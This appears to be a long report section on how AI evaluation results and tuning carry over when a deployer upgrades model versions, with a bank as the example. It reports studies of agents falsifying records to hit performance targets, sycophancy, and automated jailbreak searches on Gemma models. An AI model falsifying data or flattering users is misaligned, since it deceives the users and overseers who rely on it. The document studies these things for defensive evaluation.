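In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran the same 900 public test items on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026. They changed only the model's name between runs, the same one-line code edit a deployer makes to switch versions. The items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 hard mathematics problems and 300 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions. Each model answered each item 50 times, because a single change from right to wrong could be due to chance.

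An item counts as reliably changed only if its pass rate moves by at least 20 percentage points and chance is an unlikely explanation for the change. To check for chance, Xu and Wu used Fisher's exact test, which compares the two models' counts of right and wrong answers. They then applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. A fall from 50 right answers out of 50 to 40 would normally count, but an equal fall from 25 to 15 would not, because a model that is right half the time produces swings of that size more often by chance.

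To check the procedure, Xu and Wu pooled the two models' answers to each item, dealt them out again at random, and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. In at least 95% of these shuffles, not one item counted as changed. The real data looked very different:

| Move | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
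| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

On instruction following, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on average. Of the 300 prompts, 34 got reliably better, 25 (8.3%) got reliably worse, 167 were practically unchanged, and the results for the other 74 were inconclusive. A deployer that looked only at the average would approve the move. If one of the 25 prompts that got worse resembled the bank's privacy rule, the bank would have approved a model that is worse at following the rule it cares about most.

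Most verdicts held. In each comparison, between 54% and 80% of items were practically unchanged, and at most 24% changed reliably. But the old results don't show which items will change, so the bank has to rerun all of them.

These percentages probably overstate the change a typical deployer would see. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. They rejected several well-known tests because the models gave mixed results on only 7% to 27% of the items in a trial sample. An assistant that passes nearly all of the bank's cases has less room to change, although any change in a case it always passes must be for the worse. The items also measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, not safety, and only 10 of the 135,000 responses were refusals.

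Skipping a version reduced the total number of changes. Moving from GPT-5.4 to 5.5 reliably changed the verdicts on 59 of the instruction prompts, and moving from 5.5 to Sol changed 60. Moving directly from 5.4 to Sol changed only 72, because some of the changes cancelled out. A bank that made both moves would therefore have more verdicts to correct than one that waited for Sol, so comparing only 5.4 with Sol would understate the work of frequent migration.

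### Why one run is not enough

Many deployers would run each case once on the new model and look for failures. Xu and Wu imitated this by drawing one random answer per item from each model. The full data showed 202 reliable regressions across the nine comparisons, but the single answers went from right to wrong in only 87 of them. The single answers also went from right to wrong in 88 cases that the full data did not confirm as regressions. A deployer relying on one run would have missed more than half of the reliable regressions, and about half of the regressions it flagged would have been unconfirmed.

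Repeating the tests is affordable for a small suite. With 50 cases and 50 runs each, the bank would make 2,500 requests per model. It is harder to have a record of how the old model performed, which the bank has to collect before that version is retired. Without the old pass rate for each case, the bank can't tell whether 10 failures in 50 runs on the new model are a regression.

### When a model's habits change

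Xu and Wu scored the instruction-following answers under a strict rule, applied to each answer exactly as the model wrote it, and a loose rule, applied after removing some formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points but the loose score fell by only 0.04. Sol followed the instructions about as well as its predecessor, but more often formatted its answers in a way that broke the exact requirement.

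The gap between the two scores was 6.3 points on GPT-5.4, 5.1 on GPT-5.5 and 9.0 on Sol, so this behavior became less common and then more common. Whether it matters depends on the product. If the bank's software reads an account type from a fixed place in the model's reply, an unexpected format could make the lookup fail, but a customer reading the same reply might not notice. The same answers can pass or fail depending on the scoring method, so the bank should choose the method that matches how it uses them.

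Knowledge about which model to choose can become outdated too. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, with average scores of 1.94 and 1.71. In generation 3.0 the order reversed, with Pro at 1.46 and Flash at 1.53. If the bank had learned to use Flash for customers who push for a particular answer, Pro would have been the better choice one generation later, even though both models had become less sycophantic.

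An average can also hide a decline in one kind of behavior. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 in 26 scenarios. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on restraint in giving advice, about the same (+0.06) on handling safety carefully, and 0.56 points higher on using remembered information. The sample is small, and most other model families improved steadily. But a deployer whose product depends on restraint, as the bank's does when customers ask for stock tips, would need to test for it specifically.

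### Safety results across versions

Studies that repeat safety tests on successive models find that some newer models do better and others do worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a deployer's problem, and has since been updated to cover models from 2026. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent has a performance target that conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. It can report the shortfall or falsify patient records to reach the target.

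Each scenario comes in two wordings, one that demands the target and one that only makes it attractive, so each model has up to 80 runs. Four leading models grade each run from 0 to 5, except that no model grades its own runs. A median grade of 3 or more counts as misconduct. Li and colleagues tested nine newer models and their predecessors on the same scenarios:

| Model family and versions | Misconduct, old | Misconduct, new | Change clear of sampling noise |
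|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | Rise in rate and severity |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | Rise in rate |
| Qwen, small, 3 to 3.6 | 39.2% | 43.8% | None |
| Kimi K2 to K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | None |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | Fall in severity |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | Fall in severity |
| Qwen, large, 3 to 3.6 | 35.4% | 28.8% | None |
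| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | Fall in severity |

Misconduct became less common in five families and more common in four. Only two of the nine changes in rate are too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios, and both are increases. But the average severity of the agents' behavior clearly fell in three other families. The results therefore show that the old model's rate is an unreliable guide to the new one's, not that newer models are generally worse. A deployer that approved GPT-5.1 because of its 6.3% misconduct rate and then upgraded would have switched to a model that misbehaved more than three times as often.

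The margins of error are wide enough that even the drop of almost 12 points in Gemini's misconduct rate, measured on 40 scenarios, could be noise. The bank would have the same problem with the 20 to 50 cases Anthropic recommends starting with if it looked only at the overall pass rate. It would learn more from the same cases by running each one many times and comparing the results with that case's earlier ones.

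A verdict can fail to carry over to another task even when the model stays the same. In two of the scenarios, the agent's task is to check experimental data against a statistical threshold and write a report. Misconduct occurred in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. If results differ this much between two similar tasks, the bank should be careful about extending a verdict to a new task and a new model at once.

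### Human ratings of the same prompts

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had people instead of models judge harm. They gave 726 adversarial prompts, written by 26 professional red-teamers, to four models that accept images as well as text, and later gave the same prompts to four successors. Half of the prompts were text only, and the rest combined text with an image. The table shows how often the models produced harmful output.

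| Older and newer model | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 30% to 26% | 9% to 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% to 19% | 12% to 20% | 5% to 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% | 63% to 60% | 61% to 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% | 31% to 33% | 47% to 35% |

GPT-5 was slightly safer than GPT-4o on text but three times as likely to produce harmful output when the prompt included an image. A deployer that found few problems when testing GPT-4o with images would have been wrong to expect the same of GPT-5. The new GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often than the old ones. Fewer refusals can make an assistant more useful, but a deployer can no longer rely on the model to refuse by default.

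The sizes of these changes are less certain than their direction. Ford and colleagues used 17 raters in the first phase and 12 in the second, so part of the scoring method changed along with the models. Their main text also gives lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models than the table above does, and using those rates would make both increases larger. Some successors are also not close replacements. For example, Pixtral Large is much bigger than Pixtral 12B.

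### Security of generated code

Programs written by models offer a cleaner test because researchers can run them. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, asked 32 models from seven families to complete 119 programming tasks, 100 times each. They ran every program twice, once to test whether it worked and once to test whether it was secure. The scoring doesn't rely on a person's judgment or on a model, so every version is scored the same way.

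In all seven families, the newest main model wrote working and secure code more often than the first one tested. For OpenAI, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But a single upgrade could still make some weaknesses more common. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined in detail. A weakness that Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated returned with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

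Some findings about failures stayed valid much longer. Almost every model, old or new, failed to clean outside text before writing it to a log, which lets someone forge log entries. A deployer that required staff to review this kind of code could have kept the rule through every upgrade. Findings about a weakness that most models share are therefore likely to last longer than findings about one model's quirks. Deployers can distinguish the two by comparing several models during vetting.

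The 119 fixed tasks are older than most of the models, so they may have been in the models' training data. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that this could exaggerate the improvement over time, though it cannot explain why newer models got worse at some tasks. A deployer's unpublished test cases are less exposed to this problem. Several weaknesses are also covered by only one or two tasks, so a change in the results for one of those weaknesses may not apply more widely.

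### Replaying old adversarial tests

Ordinary test cases are the same for every model, but in adversarial testing a red team adjusts its prompts until one works on a particular model. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) studied what happens to such prompts when the model changes, using four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models.

An automated search ran three times against each generation, from different random starting points, and developed a set of adversarial prompts each time. A prompt succeeded only if a judge model classified the response as harmful and not a refusal. Mitra then replayed each set on the other three generations.

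| Model | Harmful success with newly developed prompts | Harmful success with 400 fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 4.6% |

The prompts succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time when replayed on another generation. For example, prompts developed against Gemma 3 worked 33.7% of the time on that model but 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. A new search against Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time, about five times as often as the old prompts. A deployer that tested Gemma 4 with only the old prompts might have wrongly concluded that the model was almost immune.

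A low replay rate alone is not evidence that Google had fixed the old problems. Prompts developed against the three newer generations also worked only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1, which had received no fixes in response to them. Replays on Gemma 4 succeeded even less often, at 1.4% to 2.8%, perhaps because it is safer overall. The search kept the prompts that did best against one model, so we should expect them to do worse against any other. The successful prompts listed in a red team's report on the bank's assistant should also do worse against a different model.

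The 400 fixed prompts also showed much more harmful success with Gemma 3 than with the other generations, which suggests that Mitra is wrong to argue that static tests would miss the rise entirely. But they found far fewer failures in all four generations, so they were adequate for comparing the models but not for estimating how often a determined attacker would succeed.

The kinds of failure also changed. Cybercrime prompts succeeded 47% to 83% of the time on the first three generations but only 2% on Gemma 4. The success rate for misinformation prompts rose from 17% on Gemma 2 to 80% on Gemma 3, and was still 53% on Gemma 4. A red team that concentrated on the old model's weakest area would have mostly tested for a problem that had nearly disappeared.

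Mitra's evidence for the differences between generations is limited. With three runs per model, a comparison of two models cannot give a p-value below 0.10, and the usual threshold is 0.05. This is because there are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them separate the groups completely. All three Gemma 3 runs had higher success rates than every run on Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, which is as strong a pattern as this design can show. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so the study cannot separate the effect of a new generation from that of size.

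The judge also makes the results less certain. A larger judge model agreed with 34 of the 46 harmful labels that Mitra rechecked, but the two judges' overall agreement on what was harmful was only slightly better than chance. The scoring rule made an even bigger difference. An earlier version of the paper counted every non-refusal as a success, which put replay rates as high as 52%. The corrected version, from November 2026, reached almost the opposite conclusion about replay from the same prompts and responses.

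### How model-based scoring ages

If a deployer's grader is itself a model, as Verint's was, the scoring method can change when that model is replaced.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) measured how updating the model affects LLM graders that decide how relevant a passage is to a search query. Human assessors had already graded the passages from 0 to 3. The researchers kept the grading instructions fixed and changed only the model, using successive versions from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families.

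With one standard set of instructions, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade for 56% of passages in one collection and 60% in another, while GPT-5 Mini matched only 36% and 39%. Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0%, which they describe as the share of the older model's correct grades that the newer one got wrong. That description doesn't fit the accuracy figures, because if GPT-5 Mini had got only 28% of those grades wrong, it would still have matched at least 40% of passages in the first collection. The figures fit only if 28.0% is the share of all grades, so GPT-5 Mini seems to have wrongly graded almost half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini graded correctly.

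The move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a regression rate of only 2.3%. Google made the switch suddenly, so the low rate was fortunate for deployers that used 3.7 Flash as a grader. Regression rates also depend on the grading instructions. When Yu and colleagues had the models grade with a detailed list of questions instead, GPT-5 Mini's regression rate fell to 11.5% and its overall accuracy was higher than GPT-4o Mini's. The bank can't assume that a new grader is better or worse until it has tried that grader with the bank's own instructions.

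A change of grader can go wrong in different ways, and the repair depends on which one has occurred. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same set of machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three problems:

| Problem | Example in the bank's tests | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The whole scale shifts | Every answer scores half a point higher | Adjust the pass mark |
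| The order changes | The new grader prefers answers that the old one marked down | Grade the old answers again |
| The scores stop distinguishing | Nearly every answer gets a 4 | Don't use the new grader for this task |

The third problem appeared after an upgrade from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, when the grader gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading a few of them might not have noticed the problem. The same model still distinguished good code from bad in a separate test, so the failure depended on the task. Of the other two models, one became more lenient and one perhaps slightly stricter, which contradicts the common belief that newer graders are harsher.

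Zhang and Yang propose a check that compares the old and new graders on a fixed set of examples, using about 200 calls to the model. They chose its thresholds after seeing some of their data, but it gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied essay grading and found that one upgrade within a model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. A smaller check, regrading a fixed set of 20 essays, detected four of the five shifts in the study.

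That study also lost one of its graders partway through, when the grader's provider restricted it as a legacy model. A deployer can avoid this by running its grader on an open-weight model, as Mitra did. But *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanging grader can drift away from human judgment, because customers start asking about different things or the deployer changes its policy. If the bank launched a new kind of account, a grader whose instructions predated it might mark correct answers as wrong.

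If the assistant and the grader change at the same time, the bank can separate their effects as long as it has kept the old assistant's answers and its staff's grades for them. It first runs the new grader on those answers, corrects the grader wherever its grades differ from the staff's, and then uses it to grade the new assistant.

### Whether newer models are safer anyway

A deployer might reply that none of this matters much if newer models are safer overall, and there is some evidence that they are over longer periods. One example is the improvement in code security. Another comes from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), which tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026 on the same 270 harmful instructions to a simulated hospital robot. Among the open-weight models, release date and size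 were the main influences on how safely a model responded.

However, a deployer usually moves one version at a time, and the results of a single move are much less predictable. Across the studies by Li and colleagues, Ford and colleagues, and Mitra, harmful behavior became less common in 9 of 16 moves to a newer model and more common in 7. This count is rough because the studies cover some of the same model families and many of the changes are within the margin of error. It still suggests that a deployer who knows only that a model is newer knows little about whether it is safer than the one it replaces.

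In some areas, new versions have brought little improvement for organizations to rely on. *HelpBench* (2026) scored models on the advice they give about privacy, safety and security. Within most families, scores changed by −3% to +2% from one version to the next, and only Qwen improved substantially, by 16%. Even the best model gave poor answers to some questions.

A successor that causes less harm on public tests could still be less safe in the bank's setting, for example by quoting balances too early more often. But if the new model passes the bank's own tests without any tuning, the bank has a sound reason to drop its old safety tuning. The reply is therefore plausible for many upgrades, but the bank needs working tests to know whether it applies to a particular one.

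### Designing tests for a model that will be replaced

Old vetting results are most useful for deciding what to test in the new version. If the previous version failed when customers wrote in Spanish, the bank should test Spanish early and often, but it should not assume that the new version fails there or is safe elsewhere. The bank should also record the exact model version with every result, so that nobody mistakes a finding about the old model for one about the new model.

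Fixed test cases remain valuable because the bank can run them many times on both versions and compare the results case by case. If it rewrote the cases for each new model, it could no longer make that comparison. Where the new model needs different cases, the bank can add them as a separate group and leave the old scores intact.

Adversarial tests need new work for each version. Amazon (2025) reports that while developing its Nova models, it kept expanding its safety tests based on red-teaming results, and used the accumulated cases to check that the models had not regressed on known risks. For the bank, this means keeping successful prompts from past red-teaming to check for old problems, and searching again for new ones.

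Automated grading makes both kinds of test affordable to repeat. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using model graders mainly for screening and regression testing, not for final approval of high-stakes uses. It also recommends checking them against human grades whenever the provider updates the model. The bank could use a grader to sort thousands of answers and have staff review the failures, the borderline cases and a random sample of passes.

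Some parts of a bank's testing therefore carry over to a new model much better than others. Its written cases and human grades should survive almost any change of model. In the tests by Xu and Wu, 76% to 88% of item-level results did not reliably change from one version to the next, though some of these were inconclusive. Adversarial findings lasted least well. The prompts developed against Gemma 3 had about 7% as many harmful successes on Gemma 4. A deployer that expects its model to be replaced within a year therefore has more reason to pay for staff and tools that can repeat an adversarial search than for a single red-team report. The report's list of successful prompts may be nearly useless after the next migration. Different experiments are needed to test whether the deployer's own prompts and tuned weights still work on the new model.

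## Experiments on whether prompts and fine-tuning carry over

The bank's software can send the same instructions to any model, but the bank's tuned weights fit only one base model. Researchers have tested how well each works when the model changes, mostly on programming, mathematics and data extraction, where answers are easy to check.

### Prompts tuned for another model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measured how much accuracy a deployer loses by reusing an old prompt. For each of several models, they ran an automated search for a good prompt. In each search, the model attempted a batch of problems, GPT-5 reviewed the results and rewrote the prompt, and the search kept the versions that scored best. They then gave each model the prompts found for the others.

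On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, OpenAI's o3 solved 92.3% with GPT-4o's prompt and 98.4% with its own. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, solved 68.7% with GPT-5's prompt and 79.5% with its own. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which solved 97.0% with Llama's prompt and 99.4% with its own.

Much of the gap in these results reflects the usual benefit of tuning a prompt, which the deployer misses by not repeating the work, rather than harm from the borrowed prompt. Llama also scored 68.7% with a default prompt that nobody had tuned for a particular model, so GPT-5's prompt was no worse than an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o's prompt can be seen as a default too. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar result from swapping tuned system prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference. On average, a borrowed prompt left a model's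 accuracy 1.4% below its baseline.

A deployer that upgrades to a much stronger model may not notice that tuning its prompt for the new model would improve results further. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, GPT-4o solved 5.5% and o3 solved 48.6% with the same prompt. With a prompt tuned for it, o3 solved 58.8%.

*PromptBridge* also offers a way to recover the loss. The researchers tuned prompts for the old and new models on 54 practice tasks, and GPT-5 summarized how the two sets of prompts differed. GPT-5 then used this summary to rewrite the old model's prompts for other tasks. With the old prompts, o3 averaged 63.5% across five programming benchmarks, compared with 69.0% with the rewritten prompts and 69.8% with prompts tuned directly for it, so rewriting recovered almost nine tenths of the gap. On o4-mini, the rewritten prompts scored 70.7%, against 68.0% for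 the directly tuned ones, so tuning a prompt directly for a model may not produce the best prompt for it.

Reusing prompts on a new model lowered the score less in a system of four agents that found similar problems, planned, wrote code and debugged it. When all four moved from GPT-4o to Llama, the HumanEval score fell from 92.7% to 87.6%. With a single prompt, the same move lowered it from 91.1% to 68.7%. Rewriting the four prompts added only 0.2 points, and when only the planning agent moved to Llama, the rewritten prompt did worse than the old one. A system that checks its own work seems to depend less on the exact wording of its prompts.

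### Which parts of a prompt survive

Amazon's experiment is closer to a deployer's daily work. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos et al., 2026) used 128,000 product records from an online catalog. The models had to extract attributes such as a laptop's screen size and return them in a fixed format. The researchers divided each prompt into task rules, output format and the layout suited to a particular provider's models. Their system kept the rules unchanged and searched for better versions of the other two parts.

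The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of extracted attributes that were correct with the share of correct attributes that the model extracted. All prompts are text only.

| Model | Old prompt word for word | Automatically adapted | Adapted by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.1% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| Nova Pro | 74.8% | 76.3% | Not reported |
| Nova Premier | 77.5% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
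| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.7% | 78.3% | Not reported |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.9% | 77.5% | Not reported |

Reusing the old prompt lost at most 1.5 points. Venkataraman and colleagues estimate that adapting prompts by hand takes about 60 person-days per model and adapting them automatically takes two, so a deployer could reasonably keep its old prompt if it can tolerate a slightly lower score. The adapted prompts could also be expensive to run. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adaptation raised the score by 0.6 points but increased the cost per request from 5.1 to 16.2 cents.

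The researchers conclude that task rules carry over reliably while format and layout need revision. Their system did not test changes to the rules, so it could not have found better ones. But human experts did about as well as the system on Nova Lite and Nova Premier, which suggests that keeping the rules fixed did little to limit its results. For the bank, the ban on stating a balance before the identity check should need less rewriting than the directions for formatting an account lookup.

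Prompts that rely on worked examples carry over less predictably. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened such prompts for six models and tested each on the other five. Most still worked, but in one setting a prompt shortened for a Qwen model failed on all the others. The order of the examples matters too. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which the prompts that worked best on a small model were almost unrelated to those that worked best on a much larger one (correlation 0.05).

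None of these experiments measured whether safety instructions still worked, and Wang and colleagues list changes in safety behavior as future work. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) comes somewhat closer by measuring agents' compliance under pressure on three models, which was 97.1% on Gemma, 94.5% on DeepSeek and 93.8% on GLM. The 3.3-point difference between Gemma and GLM means that failures were about twice as common on GLM. If compliance with the bank's privacy rule fell that much in a migration, breaches would about double.

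### Adding old fine-tuning to a new model

A deployer with access to the weights can try to move its fine-tuning without repeating the training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested a simple way to do this. They subtracted the old base model's weights from the old tuned model's weights, which left only the changes made by tuning. They then added those changes to the new base:

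**new tuned model ≈ new base + (old tuned model − old base)**

For example, if fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and the same weight is 0.48 in the new base model, the method adds the 0.03 difference and sets it to 0.51. It does this for every weight, with no further training.

Lin and colleagues tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 on about 16,700 Turkish examples, which raised its score on a Turkish multiple-choice knowledge test from 30.8% to 43.2%. Without tuning, Llama 3.1 scored 27.7%, lower than the untuned Llama 3.0. When they added the weight changes from tuning Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1, its score rose to 43.2%, matching the tuned Llama 3.0.

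In Sinhala, the old tuning raised Llama 3.0's score from 23.3% to 29.0%, but Llama 3.1 scored 33.0% without it and 32.3% with it. A deployer that dropped the tuning when it upgraded would not have scored lower. This fits the rival answer that newer models reduce the need for customization.

The method can transfer only what the old tuning achieved. Meta's own instruction training raised Llama 3.1's score on competition mathematics problems from 19.3% to 50.3%. Adding the weight changes from Llama 3.0's instruction training raised it only to 29.9%.

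### When the transfer fails

To find the limits of this method, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2, an open model whose developer published snapshots from different points in its training. They treated five snapshots as model versions and fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. Snapshots 1 to 3 come from a long first stage of training on general web text, and 4 and 5 come from a short second stage on higher-quality and technical material. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

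| Snapshot | Untuned | Difference from 1 added | Difference from 2 added | Difference from 3 added | Difference from 4 added | Tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.4% | 32.0% | 39.8% | – | 22.6% | 60.4% |
| 4 | 64.5% | 27.5% | 25.9% | 68.6% | – | 75.7% |
| 5 | 65.5% | 19.6% | 17.3% | 70.3% | 77.1% | 75.5% |

The difference from snapshot 4 worked slightly better on snapshot 5 than direct tuning did. The difference from snapshot 1 cut snapshot 4's accuracy by more than half, although it came from the same training examples. The carry-over share τ therefore ranges from just over 1 to well below 0. A deployer can discard a harmful difference if it tests the result, but without testing it could end up with a model worse than the untuned one.

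Closeness matters because the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. Suppose tuning strengthens the link between a unit that responds to requests for investment advice and the units that produce a refusal. If further training has given that unit a different role, the same change has a different effect. Lin and colleagues found that transfer worked best between "linearly connected" models, meaning that mixing their weights in any proportion gives a model that performs about as well as they do.

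Two models trained separately may not be linearly connected even if they have learned similar things, because the order of units in a network is arbitrary. One model might detect road signs with its tenth unit and another with its fortieth. Re-basin methods reorder one model's units to match the other's, and make the opposite change in the next layer so the model's output stays the same. Developers can then apply the same reordering to the tuning difference before adding it to the new base.

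*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. The main test used two image models with the same design but different training data. The table shows how much each method changed the new model's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | New model's accuracy | Plain addition | Re-basin first |
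|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.0% | −7.6 | +5.0 |
| House numbers | 46.0% | −22.0 | +3.6 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4% | −5.4 | +1.1 |
| Textures | 47.5% | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Reordering turned losses into gains, but the transfer still missed most of the benefit of tuning. The original tuned models scored above 95% on every task except textures, where they scored 75%, so on satellite images the transfer achieved only about a tenth of the improvement possible from tuning. The gain doubled to 10 points when ten labeled examples per category were used to adjust the strength of the change. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) proposes a newer method and says that existing ones still fall well short of direct fine-tuning.

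These methods also require the old and new models to have matching architectures. Alibaba's move from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 changed the number and type of layers and enlarged the vocabulary from about 152,000 to 248,000 tokens, so many of the old weights have no counterpart in the new model. A deployer also needs the weights of both versions, so a bank that rents a closed model can't do the subtraction or add the result to the next version.

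### Retraining from saved data

A deployer that keeps its training examples can tune the new model from scratch. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other options across real model upgrades. It tuned small models to predict how each of 19 people would tag films, and stored the tuning in an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the base model stays fixed. The table shows the average change in accuracy after each upgrade, in percentage points, compared with the old tuned model.

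| Option after the upgrade | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General film tuning only | −15.4 | −12.1 | −13.7 |
| Retrain on the person's saved tags | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Imitate the old tuned model | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

The researchers recorded the probability the old tuned model assigned to each tag for a set of films, then trained the new model to match those probabilities. This works without the person's original tags but requires access to the old tuned model, so a deployer would have to collect its outputs before its retirement date.

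Retraining restored average performance, but between 15% and 21% of the answers that the old model had got right were wrong afterward. Training the new model to imitate the old one turned fewer correct answers wrong on two of the three upgrades, but it also preserved more of the old model's mistakes. If the bank's old assistant quoted last year's overdraft fee, a model trained to imitate it could learn the same error.

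Chen and colleagues also tried copying the adapter across a smaller update that kept the model's design. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, compared with 14.3 points with general tuning alone, so the old weights kept about half of their benefit. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *ReLoRA* when they trained Llama 3.1 further to simulate updates. The old adapter did worse than before the extra training but better than no adapter.

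Old weights may still be a useful starting point for retraining. Xu and colleagues combined the old adapter with information about how the base model had changed, and reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the comparison methods. In the OLMo 2 experiment, even the harmful difference from snapshot 1 was a good starting point. Snapshot 4 reached 77.8% after retraining with it and 75.7% without it. But Chen and colleagues found that starting from the copied adapter lowered accuracy by 1.0 point when they retrained on saved tags and by 5.1 points when they used imitation. Saved data therefore looks like a safer investment than saved weights.

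Computing time should be a minor cost for a deployer with one tuned model. Xu and colleagues give an example in which retraining one adapter takes about four hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip. At that rate, a company with 2,000 adapters would need about 8,000 hours, while the bank would need about four because it has only one. The bank would spend more on writing the examples, which it does once, and on testing the model, which it has to repeat after each retraining.

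This weakens the earlier argument against tuning a model with a short life. In that example, an $80,000 tuning project that saved $10,000 a month was not worthwhile if models lasted six months and nothing carried over. But suppose $60,000 of the cost went to writing and checking conversations that the bank can reuse. Ignoring discounting, the bank would lose $20,000 on the first model but gain $40,000 on each later one. The project would break even by the end of the second model's life, as long as the new models still needed tuning and the bank could still tune them.

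### Safety tuning

No published experiment appears to have moved a deployer's own safety tuning to the provider's next model version and measured how much protection remained. A few studies have moved safety training between models in other ways.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B as a teacher, a small model whose developers had built safety into its initial training by rewriting harmful web text. Student models wrote answers to safety prompts, and training moved their choice of each next word toward the teacher's. To test whether the safety lasted, the researchers then tuned the students on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The attack success rate rose by 5.0 percentage points for a student taught this way, compared with 11.6 points for the same model with ordinary safety training.

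The student also kept more general ability than the teacher, averaging 48.2% on knowledge and reasoning tests compared with 27.4%. The method also worked on larger Llama models, which came from a different family. A deployer could in principle keep one safety teacher and use it on each new open-weight model. But this teacher had learned general safety rather than a company's own rules, and the researchers did not test successive versions of one model.

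Two other methods transfer safety more directly, but only between compatible models. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a safety adapter that can be reused on models tuned for different tasks, with its strength adjusted for each one. It works only within a family of models that share a compatible design. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) extracted a "safety vector", a direction in a model's internal activity associated with safe behavior, from two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model became safer with the other's vector, and the smaller model improved more with the larger model's vector than with its own. This transfer requires the two models to have the same internal width, and none of the other models in the study did.

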